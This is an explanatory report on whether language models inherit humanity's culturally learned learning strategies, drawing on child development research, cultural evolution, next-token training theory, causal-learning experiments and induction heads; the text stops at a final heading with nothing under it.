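# Do language models inherit humanity's culturally learned ways of learning?

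## What are culturally learned learning strategies, and how do layers of learning nest?

A learning strategy is a repeatable procedure that makes later learning or problem-solving more successful. Examples include checking each line of a calculation and studying a worked example before trying a problem alone. People work out some strategies for themselves and pick up many others from parents, teachers, workmates and books. A culturally learned learning strategy is one that people pass on in this way and alter over generations. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text that people wrote. That text is full of people explaining, checking and showing one another how to find things out, which raises the question of whether the models pick up the strategies along with the facts. The terms used to discuss this question come from research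 on people.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a child wants to know whether a steeper ramp makes a ball roll farther. She sets up a steep, smooth ramp with a golf ball and a shallow, rough ramp with a rubber ball. The golf ball rolls farther, but she has learned almost nothing about steepness, because the surface or the ball could explain the result just as well. She needs to change only the slope and keep everything else the same, which psychologists call the control-of-variables strategy.

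Chen and Klahr (1999), in *All Other Things Being Equal*, tried to teach it to 87 children aged seven to ten at two private schools in Pennsylvania. The children tested springs, ramps and objects sinking in water, and each apparatus had four features, each with two possible values. About a third of the children experimented freely and then had a short lesson, in which an experimenter showed them good and bad comparisons, asked which were which, and explained why. Throughout, the experimenter also asked these children why they had set up each test that way and whether they could "tell for sure" from the result. Another third got the questions without the lesson, and the rest got neither.

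Children in the taught group ran properly controlled tests on 34 percent of trials before the lesson and 65 percent right after it. About a week later, the figures were 61 and 64 percent on two kinds of apparatus they had not yet used. Children who got only the questions did not improve significantly. Seven months later, children who had taken part judged other people's experiments on paper, about baking cookies or growing plants. Of those who had been in fourth grade, 79 percent got at least 13 of 15 right, compared with 15 percent of classmates who had never taken part. The younger children showed no significant advantage.

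The taught children ended up with more accurate beliefs about what makes a spring stretch or an object sink, though the lesson did not aim to teach them anything about springs or ramps. They got those beliefs from tests they had designed themselves. This finding matters most here, but it is also the least certain. Chen and Klahr measured beliefs before and after at only one of the two schools. The taught children were the only group to improve significantly, but the difference in improvement between the groups fell short of the usual significance threshold (p = .093). The study gives good evidence that the children learned the strategy and applied it to new apparatus. It gives weaker evidence that the strategy then led them to new facts, as one would expect from a strategy for designing tests.

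Some of the other children did discover the strategy, but they didn't use it consistently. Of the children who got questions and no lesson, 63 percent ran a controlled test and correctly explained why at least once. After that first success, they failed to do so on 68 percent of their later trials, compared with 24 percent for the taught children. Chen and Klahr had pointed out beforehand that a badly designed experiment gives no sign of being bad, since one ramp still comes out ahead and the child has a result. Children can't easily learn by trial and error when their errors look like successes, so a teacher supplies information that their own experience mostly doesn't.

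The strategy has limits. If only one of eight switches turns on a light, testing them one by one can take seven tries, while testing half of them at once and halving again takes three. The Psychonomic Society's *Strategies children use to learn about cause-and-effect* makes the general point that testing several candidates together is more efficient when there is a single cause to find. Learners also don't always need to get the whole procedure from someone else. Sometimes they get only a hint about which question to ask. In *Is Developing Scientific Thinking All About Learning to Control Variables?*, Kuhn and Dean (2005) merely suggested to low-performing sixth graders that they focus on a single factor, and this had significant effects on how the children handled the other factors.

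The origin of the strategy itself is clearer. Lorch and colleagues (2010) describe it as the basis of the experimental method, which scientists developed to guard against errors in reasoning. A child who learns it in an afternoon benefits from this long history without knowing anything about it.

A teacher could instead have told the child that balls roll farther off steep ramps. The child would then have inherited a true and useful fact about ramps. The strategy, by contrast, is an inherited way of getting knowledge. It contains no facts about ramps, and it also works on springs, cookies and questions that her teacher never thought of. Deciding what language models inherit is difficult mostly because text carries both knowledge and strategies for getting it, often in the same sentence.

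### Three layers, one inside another

The child in the experiment relied on her teacher, but also on a brain, inherited from her ancestors, that could learn from a lesson. We can call a process a layer of learning if it retains what works, on its own timescale, and shapes another learning process. People have three such layers.

In genetic evolution, DNA changes through mutation and recombination, survival and reproduction select among the variants, and the genome stores the result. This takes many generations. In individual learning, one nervous system changes over seconds or years. Much of the selection comes from the consequences of actions, as rewarding actions become more likely and painful ones less likely. The brain stores what was learned until death. In the cultural layer, a population's beliefs, techniques and practices vary. Selection happens when people copy one practice rather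 than another, when a teacher keeps one explanation and drops a clumsier one, or when a group with a better technique grows or attracts imitators. Many brains, books, tools and institutions store the result, so a technique can outlive everyone who first used it.

In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) arranges such processes in a "Tower of Generate-and-Test." Each floor has a way of producing candidates and a way of weeding them out. Darwinian creatures, on the ground floor, have fixed designs and survive or die depending on them. Above them, Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out actions and repeat those that bring a reward. On the next floor up, Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first try out actions in an inner model of the world, so they can reject a bad action without being killed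 by it.

Gregorian creatures are at the top, and they equip their inner models with tools that other people designed. Dennett named them after the psychologist Richard Gregory, who observed that a pair of scissors is both a product of intelligence and a source of it, since someone given scissors can do cleverer things. Words and methods are tools of this kind. Two years later, in *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett added that imported tools improve both the generating and the testing of ideas, so that their users learn "how to think better about what they should think about next."

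The child with the ramps is a Gregorian creature in this sense. When she imagines a test, she uses a rule she learned from someone else to reject confounded comparisons before she builds them.

Dennett called the tower "outrageously oversimplified" in 1994, and Dennett (2018) still described it as an idealized way to mark a few landmark differences. For layers of learning, it raises the question of whether a creature on a higher floor also belongs to the lower ones. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, thinks Dennett mostly wrote as if the categories excluded one another, and prefers to let them nest. Dennett's wording in the 1990s is more compatible with nesting than this suggests, since it makes Skinnerian creatures a subset of Darwinian ones, and Gregorian creatures a subset of a subset of a subset. Godfrey-Smith defines a tower as any case where one capacity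 never appears without another beneath it.

Some evidence from animals fits this pattern. A nematode worm with 302 neurons is capable of classical conditioning, which means learning that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs did. Learning from the consequences of one's own actions has been found in fewer groups of animals and, if we take the published surveys at face value, only in groups that are also capable of classical conditioning. Godfrey-Smith treats the surveys with caution because researchers seldom publish failures to find learning, and many experiments mix the two kinds together.

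Godfrey-Smith's case also shows that "selection" fits individual learning only loosely. In classical conditioning, the animal learns that the bell comes before the food without trying anything out. Dennett held that every adaptive improvement must depend on some form of generate-and-test. Godfrey-Smith's sequence gives generate-and-test an important role but mixes it with other kinds of learning. This looser view seems safer, and the definition of a layer requires only that the process retain what works.

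The layers of human learning nest in a fairly definite way. Genes supply a body and a brain that can learn. Each person needs individual learning to take in culture, and culture then changes how that person learns next. Culture can also affect genes. If people depend on culture for long enough, genes that make them better at absorbing it can spread. Researchers have long disagreed about how far this has gone.

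### Cognitive gadgets and their critics

In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2019), a summary of a 2018 book, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that culture shapes the mechanisms of thought as well as its contents. Heyes compares beliefs, ideas and skills to grist, and the mental mechanisms that process them to mills. Most researchers who study cultural evolution have tried to explain the grist and have attributed the mills to genes. Heyes thinks that many distinctively human mills, including imitation, language and the ability to work out what others are thinking, are "cognitive gadgets", mechanisms whose useful features come mainly from selection among cultural variants.

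On this account, the genetic starter kit is modest. People are more tolerant of one another than other apes are, they attend to faces and voices from birth, and they have more powerful versions of general abilities other animals share, such as associative learning and working memory. These small differences keep children near experts and attentive to them. Years of conversation, demonstration and correction then build the specialised mechanisms.

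Literacy is the clearest case. Practised readers have effective brain mechanisms dedicated to reading, but writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for genes to have produced mechanisms specifically for it. Teachers show, instruct, correct and encourage children, who gradually develop reading mechanisms that resemble their teachers' own.

Reading is certainly not innate, yet it occupies a specialised region of the brain and can be disrupted by a heritable disorder, dyslexia. Researchers have taken each of these features as a sign that an ability is innate, but the example of reading means that neither can settle the question for other abilities.

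Heyes proposes a different test, which is whether the child's environment contains enough information to explain the ability. If it contains too little, genes must supply the rest, but if it contains plenty and the ability varies with what other people pass on, culture is the better explanation. In one of the best examples, deaf people who learned Nicaraguan Sign Language early in its history, when it had few words for mental states, were worse at recognising that someone else held a false belief than a group who learned it later, when it had more. The early learners were ten years older, which should have helped them if people learned to understand other minds by private reflection.

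The rules people use to decide whom to learn from are closer to learning strategies. Many animals attend more to some companions than to others. Adults and older children also use rules that they can state, such as copying the boat builder with the biggest fleet. These rules differ between societies. For example, Fijians are less likely than Westerners to seek advice from people with more formal education. Heyes calls such rules metacognitive because they represent who knows what, and argues that people learn them from one another.

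In *Knowing Ourselves Together* (2020), Heyes, Dan Bang, Nicholas Shea, Christopher Frith and Stephen Fleming extended the idea to explicit metacognition in general, the ability to represent and report how one's own thinking is going. People use this ability when they tell a colleague "I'm fairly sure, but check the second figure." Heyes and her colleagues proposed that people learn it from others, and that cultural selection favoured it because it helps groups decide and act together. If they are right, much of what makes a person an effective learner, such as noticing that an answer feels shaky and going back over it, has a cultural origin.

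The case for a cultural origin is much more contestable for metacognition than for reading. Monkeys will decline a hard trial when they have the option, and very young children turn to a parent for help when they don't know an answer. Both seem sensitive to their own uncertainty without having been taught to be. The standard reply is that animals and infants share an implicit sensitivity, which is different from the explicit kind that people can put into words. That distinction could be a convenient way to dismiss the evidence, but Heyes describes a way to test it. Researchers would train an animal to seek a reward after decisions it has probably got right, then reverse the rule so that seeking the reward works only after decisions it has probably got wrong. An animal that explicitly represents its own confidence should be able to learn the reversed rule. Until tests like this give clear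 results, the cultural origin of metacognition is little more than a reasonable hypothesis.

Several of the commentaries published with Heyes's summary stressed the role of biology. Badcock, Constant and Ramstead objected to any sharp division between nature, nurture and culture. They argued that evolved dispositions influence which cultural practices catch on, and that the starter kit probably exists because information from other people became so important for survival. Jablonka and colleagues noted that the mouth, larynx and lungs all have genetic specialisations for speech, and saw no reason to think the cognitive system had escaped the same evolutionary pressure. Del Giudice raised genetic assimilation, in which genes gradually take over part of a job that learning used to do. He also pointed out that Heyes had misreported a twin study of imitation, which attributed about 30 percent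 of the variation at age two to genes.

In reply, Heyes accepted the correction and much of the general picture, agreeing that no ability comes from culture alone and that "gadget" and "instinct" are two ends of a continuum. But Heyes did not accept complexity as an excuse for not finding out what each influence contributed, since a cook can learn what flour contributes to a cake by varying the flour. Heyes had looked for evidence that these abilities had been genetically assimilated, such as faster learning under natural conditions than unnatural ones, and had found none. Heyes attributed the vocal organs mostly to genetic selection, but still attributed language processing to culture.

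This seems right as a point about method, but it doesn't settle the argument about language. Heyes concedes in the same work that the dispute between genetic and cultural accounts of language no longer looks resolvable by evidence. But none of these objections applies to reading or the control of variables, which nobody attributes to dedicated genes. Imitation and mind-reading fall somewhere between those skills and language. Someone can believe that children are born with a good deal of grammar and still accept that people acquire ways of learning from their culture.

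Baggs, Raja and Anderson raised a different objection, which bears more directly on learning strategies. They doubted that grist and mill can be separated. When someone writes down the steps of a long division, the marks on paper look like grist, yet they are also part of the thinking. Heyes replied that nothing is lost by treating the paper as an input to a mind that stays in the head. That may be right, but the example shows how easily one thing can be both grist and mill. The control-of-variables strategy is also both, since it is a rule that a teacher can state in a sentence and a procedure that changes what a child learns afterwards. "Learning strategy" is therefore a broader term than "cognitive gadget". It covers both reading and a tip about ramps, whether or not the tip builds a new mechanism in the brain.

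### Luria's syllogisms and the Vai script

If culture supplies ways of thinking, people from different cultures should approach the same problem differently. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria looked for such differences in 1931 and 1932, in villages of Uzbekistan and Kirghizia undergoing collectivisation and a literacy campaign. His account appeared in English in 1976 as *Cognitive Development: Its Cultural and Social Foundations*. In the best-known interviews, villagers were told that all bears in the Far North, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. They were then asked what colour the bears there are.

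Many of those who could not read declined to answer, saying that they had never been to the place and that the interviewer should ask someone who had. Villagers with even a little schooling, or with experience of running a collective farm, mostly answered "white" readily. Luria concluded that a new way of reasoning had come with the new way of life.

The refusals are not failures of logic. Someone who believes people should speak only about what they have seen, and who hasn't seen these bears, correctly concludes that they should say nothing. The schooled villagers seem to have learned a convention for handling a certain kind of question: they treat the statements as true, add nothing of their own, and say what follows. This convention is itself a learning strategy, because it lets people learn from descriptions of places they will never visit. Luria's study can't show where the convention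 came from, because schooling, reading and new kinds of work reached these villages at about the same time.

In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole reported on the Vai people of Liberia, some of whom could read and write without having gone to school. The Vai have their own script, which a Vai speaker devised in the nineteenth century. People learned it from friends and relatives and used it for letters and records. Other Vai had learned to read Arabic by studying the Qur'an, others had learned to read English in government schools, and many did not read at all. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare literate people who had not gone to school with literate people who had.

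Reading and writing Vai brought no general improvement in reasoning. English schooling did improve performance on syllogisms and similar problems, most consistently when people had to explain their answers. The other literacies had narrower effects that matched how people used them. Vai readers, who were used to writing letters to people elsewhere, gave clearer instructions for a board game to someone who could not see it. They were also better at piecing together speech heard slowly, syllable by syllable, much as readers piece together syllables in the Vai script. People who had studied the Qur'an did better at a memory task in which a list grew by one item at a time, similar to how they had memorised verses.

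People chose or happened into these forms of schooling and literacy, so hidden differences between the groups could explain some of this. Still, the match between practice and skill is hard to explain by chance. People got better at what they practised, which counts against the simple idea that contact with writing makes people better thinkers. Similarly, a language model's training text includes products of schooling, such as explanations and worked answers, but that alone doesn't show which of the underlying practices the model has acquired.

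### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The training program runs through a huge body of text, compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of one half gives an error of about 0.69 and a probability of one quarter gives about 1.39. This procedure has no special treatment for learning strategies. If a textbook explains how to run a fair test on two ramps, training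 adjusts the model to predict that explanation in the same way as it would a recipe or a football report.

Mid-training is a later, smaller stage of the same next-token training, on data that developers have selected. That data now often includes synthetic reasoning traces, which are worked solutions that another model wrote. Next-token training produces a base model, which continues text well but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or earn rewards.

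In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a scoring system gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the rewarded outputs more likely. For reasoning tasks, the reward usually depends on whether the final answer is correct. The model no longer has to match anyone's text, so in principle it could learn a procedure that no person has written down.

A kind of learning continues after the weights stop changing. In in-context learning, a model performs a new task from examples or instructions in its prompt, the text that a user gives it. Someone could paste in a lesson on controlling variables and then ask for an experiment on springs. The model might follow the lesson, but its weights would not change. Models also commonly write out a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning before the answer. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model produces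 the next, rather like the steps of long division on paper.

A model that changes one factor at a time when it designs an experiment could therefore have learned to do so from a textbook in pretraining, another model's worked solutions, a reward for correct answers, or its prompt. Only some of these routes count as inheriting a human strategy. To count, the behaviour would have to depend on human text, help the model learn something new, and share distinctive features with the particular human practice it came from.

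## How could predicting text pass on a way of learning?

If a model picks up a learning strategy from human text during pretraining, it does so because the strategy makes that text easier to predict. For a text of T tokens, the training loss is the average of the errors on the individual tokens:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it after processing all the earlier ones. Averaged over a large body of text, this loss splits into two parts:

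average loss = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

Here q is the real distribution of continuations, meaning how often writers continue the text so far in each possible way. The entropy H(q) is the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect predictor. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real ones and is zero only when they match. Training can lower only this term.

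The next line of a text often results from a procedure that the writer carried out. A line of arithmetic ends in a particular number because somebody multiplied, and proofs, diagnoses and reports of experiments are often similar. A model could memorise that 17 × 6 is 102, but it couldn't memorise every product of two four-digit numbers, so to predict those it needs something that works like multiplication. Modelling a procedure lowers the loss on all the texts that the procedure produced, including ones the model has never processed. But the loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns, so training doesn't favour the real procedure over a shortcut that predicts the text equally well.

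### Two writers

Different writers follow different procedures, and their texts seldom come with a label. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, describe how an ideal predictor would handle this. They suppose that a hidden "concept" governs each document, as the conventions of a short biography lead from a name to a nationality to an occupation. If we let z stand for a writer's procedure, which stretches their idea a little, the prediction is an average over possible procedures:

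p(next | text so far) = Σ_z p(next | z, text so far) × p(z | text so far)

The weight on each procedure is proportional to how common it was to begin with, multiplied by how well it explains the text so far:

p(z | text so far) ∝ p(z) × p(text so far | z)

Suppose half the writers of worked solutions are checkers, who write a line of checking after 90 percent of steps, and half are non-checkers, who do so after 10 percent. Before the first step, the predictor gives a check a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. If a check follows the first step, the probability that the writer is a checker rises to 0.9. The probability of a check after the second step is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the average loss there falls to 0.47. After two checks in a row, the probability that the writer is a checker is about 0.99, the probability of another check is 0.89, and the average loss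 is 0.35. A predictor given the writer's type would average 0.33, while one that never distinguished the two types would stay at 0.69.

So far the model has learned only when to expect a check. Now suppose the writer makes a mistake in the third step and puts 17 × 6 = 112. A writer who doesn't check will carry 112 into the next line, while one who does will probably write that 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, so the answer should have been 102. To give "102" a high probability, the model has to work out 102 somehow. Predicting a careful writer well therefore requires some ability to do what the writer does, which is the main reason to think next-token training could pass on a strategy as well as descriptions of it.

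Small networks trained to predict text infer what type of author wrote it. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) generated a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles by three types of author. Two types held different sets of beliefs, and the third believed everything in both sets. A network was trained to predict the articles without labels identifying their authors. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could still identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98 percent accuracy. Setting that state to the average for one type made the network write that type's beliefs 89 percent of the time.

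Those authors differed in their beliefs, whereas chess players differ in how well they choose moves, which is closer to a procedure. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model to predict the next character in records of 16 million human games. Its internal state came to reflect the players' strength. The model beat the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish in about 70 percent of games from a normal starting position, but in only 16.7 percent of games that began with 20 random moves. Karvonen then added to the model's internal state a vector that separated strong players' games from weak players' games, and the win rate after random moves rose to 43.2 percent. So the model already had some ability to play better in these games but wasn't using it. One likely explanation, which Karvonen suggests, is that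 the random moves looked like bad players' moves, so the model predicted more bad moves. A model might likewise have learned a careful way of working from its training text and still not use it after a careless prompt.

The weighted average better describes what training pushes a model towards than how real models work internally. Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial documents generated by five concepts, and the models became more accurate as their prompts contained more examples. The improvement disappeared when all the training documents came from a single concept, or when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. In this setting, the models could select a known procedure but not extend to a new one. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that the in-context predictions of large models break a condition that any learner following the weighted average exactly must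 satisfy. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) found different internal changes when a model continued running text than when it answered from a list of examples, and they suggest that it switches between several mechanisms.

### What text leaves out

The checker in the example left her checks on the page, but most writers delete theirs before publishing. Without the checks, her text would differ from a careless writer's only by having fewer mistakes. The model could still learn to predict correct answers, but it would have far less evidence of how she got them.

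Scientific papers leave out many failures. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a comparison in which 96 percent of standard psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44 percent of Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. Another study that Lee cites found that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results from a set of publicly funded experiments. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point out that laboratories also have knowledge they never write down. For instance, battery researchers know which published recipes need an undocumented adjustment and which materials several groups have tried and dropped. Bisht and colleagues conclude that a corpus filtered for success "cannot teach how and when to abandon a hypothesis."

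That conclusion seems too strong for language models in general. Models also train on forum threads in which people debug a program over thirty messages, and on teachers' corrections of bad homework. Lee acknowledges that no experiment yet supports the argument about how missing failures affect models. But failures are underrepresented in text, and not only in text about laboratory work, since even mathematical text rarely shows anyone turning back from a wrong approach.

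Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, tested how much the thinking left out of text matters. They treat web text as the compressed end product of a longer process of thought. They had GPT-4o-mini write out the background knowledge and reasoning that seemed to lie behind each passage in a collection of mathematical web pages, then continued training a weaker model, with about one billion weights, on the expanded pages. The trained model solved 25.4 percent of the competition problems in the MATH test set, compared with 5.7 percent after training on the same amount of raw text and 19.4 percent after training on step-by-step paraphrases of the pages.

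Some of this gain presumably came from knowledge already in GPT-4o-mini. In a second experiment, though, the small model wrote the missing thoughts itself after a little initial help, and it kept improving for at least three rounds of writing and retraining. The finished text evidently contained enough information for a model to reconstruct some useful reasoning. These results can't show whether the original writers reasoned the same way.

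Even if writers published everything, there would be a second obstacle, because someone who only reads about experiments never gets to choose one. If D and E rise together in a set of records, D might cause E, or something else might cause both. An experimenter can test whether D causes E by setting D and seeing what happens to E. The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued in 2018 that systems which only fit patterns in data can learn only associations, whatever objective they optimise. If that applies to pretraining, a model could learn a lot about which things go together without ever learning how to find out what causes what.

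### Learning to experiment from someone else's experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether an agent that had only watched experiments could then run its own and learn from them. They begin their reply to Pearl by pointing out that passive data can contain interventions. For example, someone who reads a scientific paper still gets experimental data, even though they didn't run the experiments.

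Their first environment had five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed every episode. The agent first made five interventions, each time setting one variable to a high or low value and observing all five. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and was rewarded according to the result. A programmed expert played close to perfectly by intervening on each variable in turn, working out the causal structure, and choosing the best action for the goal. Lampinen and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the expert's actions, much as pretraining teaches a model to predict a writer's next word, and the network took no actions of its own during training.

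They also designed the training episodes so that D never affected E, even indirectly, in any of the 1,277 causal structures used. The two could still be correlated, because other variables could influence both. In the test, the goal was to maximise E, and D was on the strongest path of influence to E. A network that had learned only facts about the training world would have learned that changing D does not affect E.

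The network earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices were closer to the expert's than those of four simpler policies. One of these policies repeated whichever action had produced the highest value of the target during the experiments, and two relied on correlations. The network had learned to use the results of its own experiments, even when they indicated a causal link it had never encountered.

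Two follow-up tests make this more convincing. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed the experimental phase or let the network observe the variables without setting any, so the network needed the experiments and wasn't succeeding through some prior guess about the graphs. Watching experiments was also enough only when the experiments were varied. With only 428 training structures, the network handled new ones less well, and with 195 it did poorly and overfitted, fitting its training cases at the expense of new ones.

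The experimenting was easy because the expert always went through the variables in order. In a harder version, a cue marked five of ten variables as relevant, and the expert tested only those five. The network still intervened once on each relevant variable, and on no others, when given combinations of relevant variables that were not in its training data. It had adapted a modest kind of experimental design to new cases.

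In a more complicated game, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and in each episode one of these features secretly determined the reward. Agents could first experiment by transforming objects, then had to pick up the object that was the odd one out in that feature. They learned this much better when they also had to predict short explanations of each result, such as a sentence naming shape as the feature that mattered. In a related test, every rewarded object in training was unique in all three features, so the rewards alone could not show which feature mattered. Explanations resolved this ambiguity, as a teacher's comment can. Agents trained to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and the same held for colour and texture.

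Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights and no training beyond next-token prediction, on a text version of the game. The prompt contained four complete example games in which only two of the three features were ever correct, and in the test game the third was correct. Chinchilla could experiment and then choose correctly, but only if the example games included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had picked the best of ten candidate prompts, but they scored the candidates only on the two familiar features, so the choice did not depend on results for the third.

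In these example games, the expert always tried colour, then shape, then texture. In a variation with fewer failures, the expert stopped experimenting as soon as it found the right feature, and Chinchilla did much worse on games where texture was the answer. The new examples each showed at most one failed experiment, but they also never showed a test of texture, so we can't attribute the result to the missing failures alone. Still, it suggests that it matters how much of an investigation the record preserves.

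These experiments show that passive learning can produce a working strategy for experimenting, but not that ordinary web text does. The expert was a program that recorded every intervention and outcome, the causal structures were small, and the network had an unlimited supply of new episodes. Chinchilla's case is closer to the question because its general abilities came from text, but its prompt included four demonstrations of the strategy. Pretraining enabled it to follow and extend a strategy it was shown, which is a weaker ability than having a strategy it can use without demonstrations.

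### Style without ability

Many people suspect that imitation passes on little more than the look of expertise, and in 2023 they had good evidence. Developers had begun to train small public models on ChatGPT's answers, and some said their models nearly matched it. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained several such models, with up to 13 billion weights and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters judged about 70 percent of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

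The copies had learned ChatGPT's style, but the raters mostly missed their errors. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model before imitation training did so 13 percent of the time, and the most heavily trained copy did so 81 percent of the time, about as often as ChatGPT did on a second attempt. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the larger model's score fell from 20 to 15 after broad imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31.

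Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation can work when it is narrow. When they trained the same model on a narrow set of ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions, its score rose to 27. Starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data. They concluded that a model gets most of its abilities in pretraining, and that a small amount of later imitation mainly affects how it presents them. This leaves open whether pretraining can pass on a strategy, since pretraining is also imitation, on roughly a thousand times as much text. Their copies were also trained on answers, and an answer in the form of a tidy list contains plenty of evidence about formatting but hardly any about how to find things out.

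Later researchers changed what models imitated. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) describes models that learned to solve problems by searching after they were trained on written records of searches, including the mistakes and backtracking. In another counterexample, from Ruan and colleagues, a small model became much better at mathematics by imitating a stronger model's reasoning. However, the gains from imitation alone can be small. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reviews work in which models were trained on errors followed directly by corrections, and reports that the effects looked weak until reinforcement learning strengthened them.

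The objection is partly right. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compares two ways of training models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models trained on records of searching and backtracking learned to follow the particular search paths in those records. They copied the mistakes as well as the corrections, whereas a child would understand that the point was to get the right answer. Models trained only on correct solutions were free to find more efficient routes and avoided many of the wasted steps. So imitation can pass on a working procedure, but it may pass on the procedure's faults too. Those faults are useful for tracing inheritance, because a model is unlikely to develop the same unnecessary steps independently.

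### Three tests of inheritance

No standard test exists for whether a model has inherited a learning strategy from people, so this report uses three criteria of its own. A strategy has to pass all three to count as inherited, because each rules out a different way of being misled.

The first test is whether the strategy depends on human text. It should weaken or disappear when the training data lack human writing that uses or describes it. The dependence can be indirect, as when a model trains on reasoning written by another model that learned from people. Running controlled comparisons would pass the test if a model did so after ordinary pretraining but not after the same pretraining with every account of an experiment removed. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) describe a way of learning that fails. They trained a model entirely on sequences from randomly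 generated programs. With its weights fixed, the model became steadily better at predicting Wikipedia in six languages as it processed more text in each. This is a useful way of learning from context, but the model can't have inherited it from human writing, because its training data contained none.

The second test is whether the model uses the strategy to learn something that wasn't in its training data or prompt. The network that discovered D's effect on E passes, though it fails the first test because its expert was a program. The copies of ChatGPT fail the second test because imitating its overviews, lists and confident summaries did not help them find out anything.

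The third test is whether the model reproduces details of a particular human practice that the task doesn't require and that a model would be unlikely to reach by another route. In long division, for example, French schools put the divisor to the right of the number being divided and American schools put it to the left, but the answer is the same. A model that switched layouts with the language of the question would pass. General resemblance to people is not enough. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich found that the model trained on random programs could usually pick the larger of two numbers when one was twice the other, but did much worse when they were close. Children show the same pattern before they learn to calculate, and this model had no human text to get it from.

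## Does the ability to learn from examples in a prompt depend on human text?

If a user types "fly, flew; sing, sang; bring," into a language model, it will usually answer "brought", although the prompt never mentions the past tense. This is called in-context learning. It looks like a strategy that models could have inherited from people, who also learn from worked examples and write many of them down. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained a model on random programs, and it developed some in-context learning without any human text. But ordinary language models are trained on human text, and several researchers have argued that particular features of that text gave them the ability.

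Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, give a definition that doesn't mention language at all. A task is a rule f that turns each input into an output. The prompt contains n examples of the rule,

E = ((x₁, f(x₁)), …, (xₙ, f(xₙ)))

followed by a new input x that is not among them. With its weights fixed, the model M produces an answer ŷ = M(E, x), and it succeeds if ŷ = f(x).

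In the verb example, f turns the present tense into the past. One correct answer is weak evidence that the model learned this rule from the prompt, since a model trained on English has already learned the past tense of "bring" and only has to identify the task. Better evidence comes from success on rules that are unlikely to appear in the training data, and from accuracy that rises with more examples in the prompt. Researchers also use "in-context learning" more loosely, for any improvement in predicting the later parts of a text from the earlier parts.

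### How an induction head works

The best-understood mechanism for in-context learning is a small circuit called an induction head. Most language models are transformers, a type of network with many components called attention heads. At each position in a text, an attention head assigns weights to the positions so far and copies information from those with high weights.

Suppose a story begins "Zorbel Quint arrived late" and later continues "Everyone blamed Zorbel". The model can't have memorised what follows "Zorbel", because the name is made up. If we treat each word as one token, two attention heads can still predict "Quint":

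1. A head in an early layer copies information from each token to the one after it. The model's internal state at "Quint" then records that the previous token was "Zorbel".
2. At the second "Zorbel", a head in a later layer compares the current token with these records. The record at "Quint" matches, so that position gets a high weight.
3. The later head copies "Quint" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

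The later head is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes its two operations as prefix matching and copying, and writes the pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. The circuit works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. It amounts to a very simple way of learning from experience, which is to predict that whatever happened last time will happen again.

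Repeating a surname is much simpler than learning a task, but the same paper argues that induction heads also play a major part in in-context learning generally, even in large models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) tested this by scoring every attention head in some widely used models on prefix matching, then disabling the top-scoring 1 or 3 percent. It concluded that the heads are essential for learning from a few examples, and that the matching is "fuzzy", so the earlier case doesn't have to be identical to the current one.

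Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found attention heads that copy whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. These heads handled tasks such as translating a word. When the researchers disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have copied exactly. The researchers suggest that the concept heads may matter more widely for in-context learning.

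### Bursts, rare words and parallel phrases

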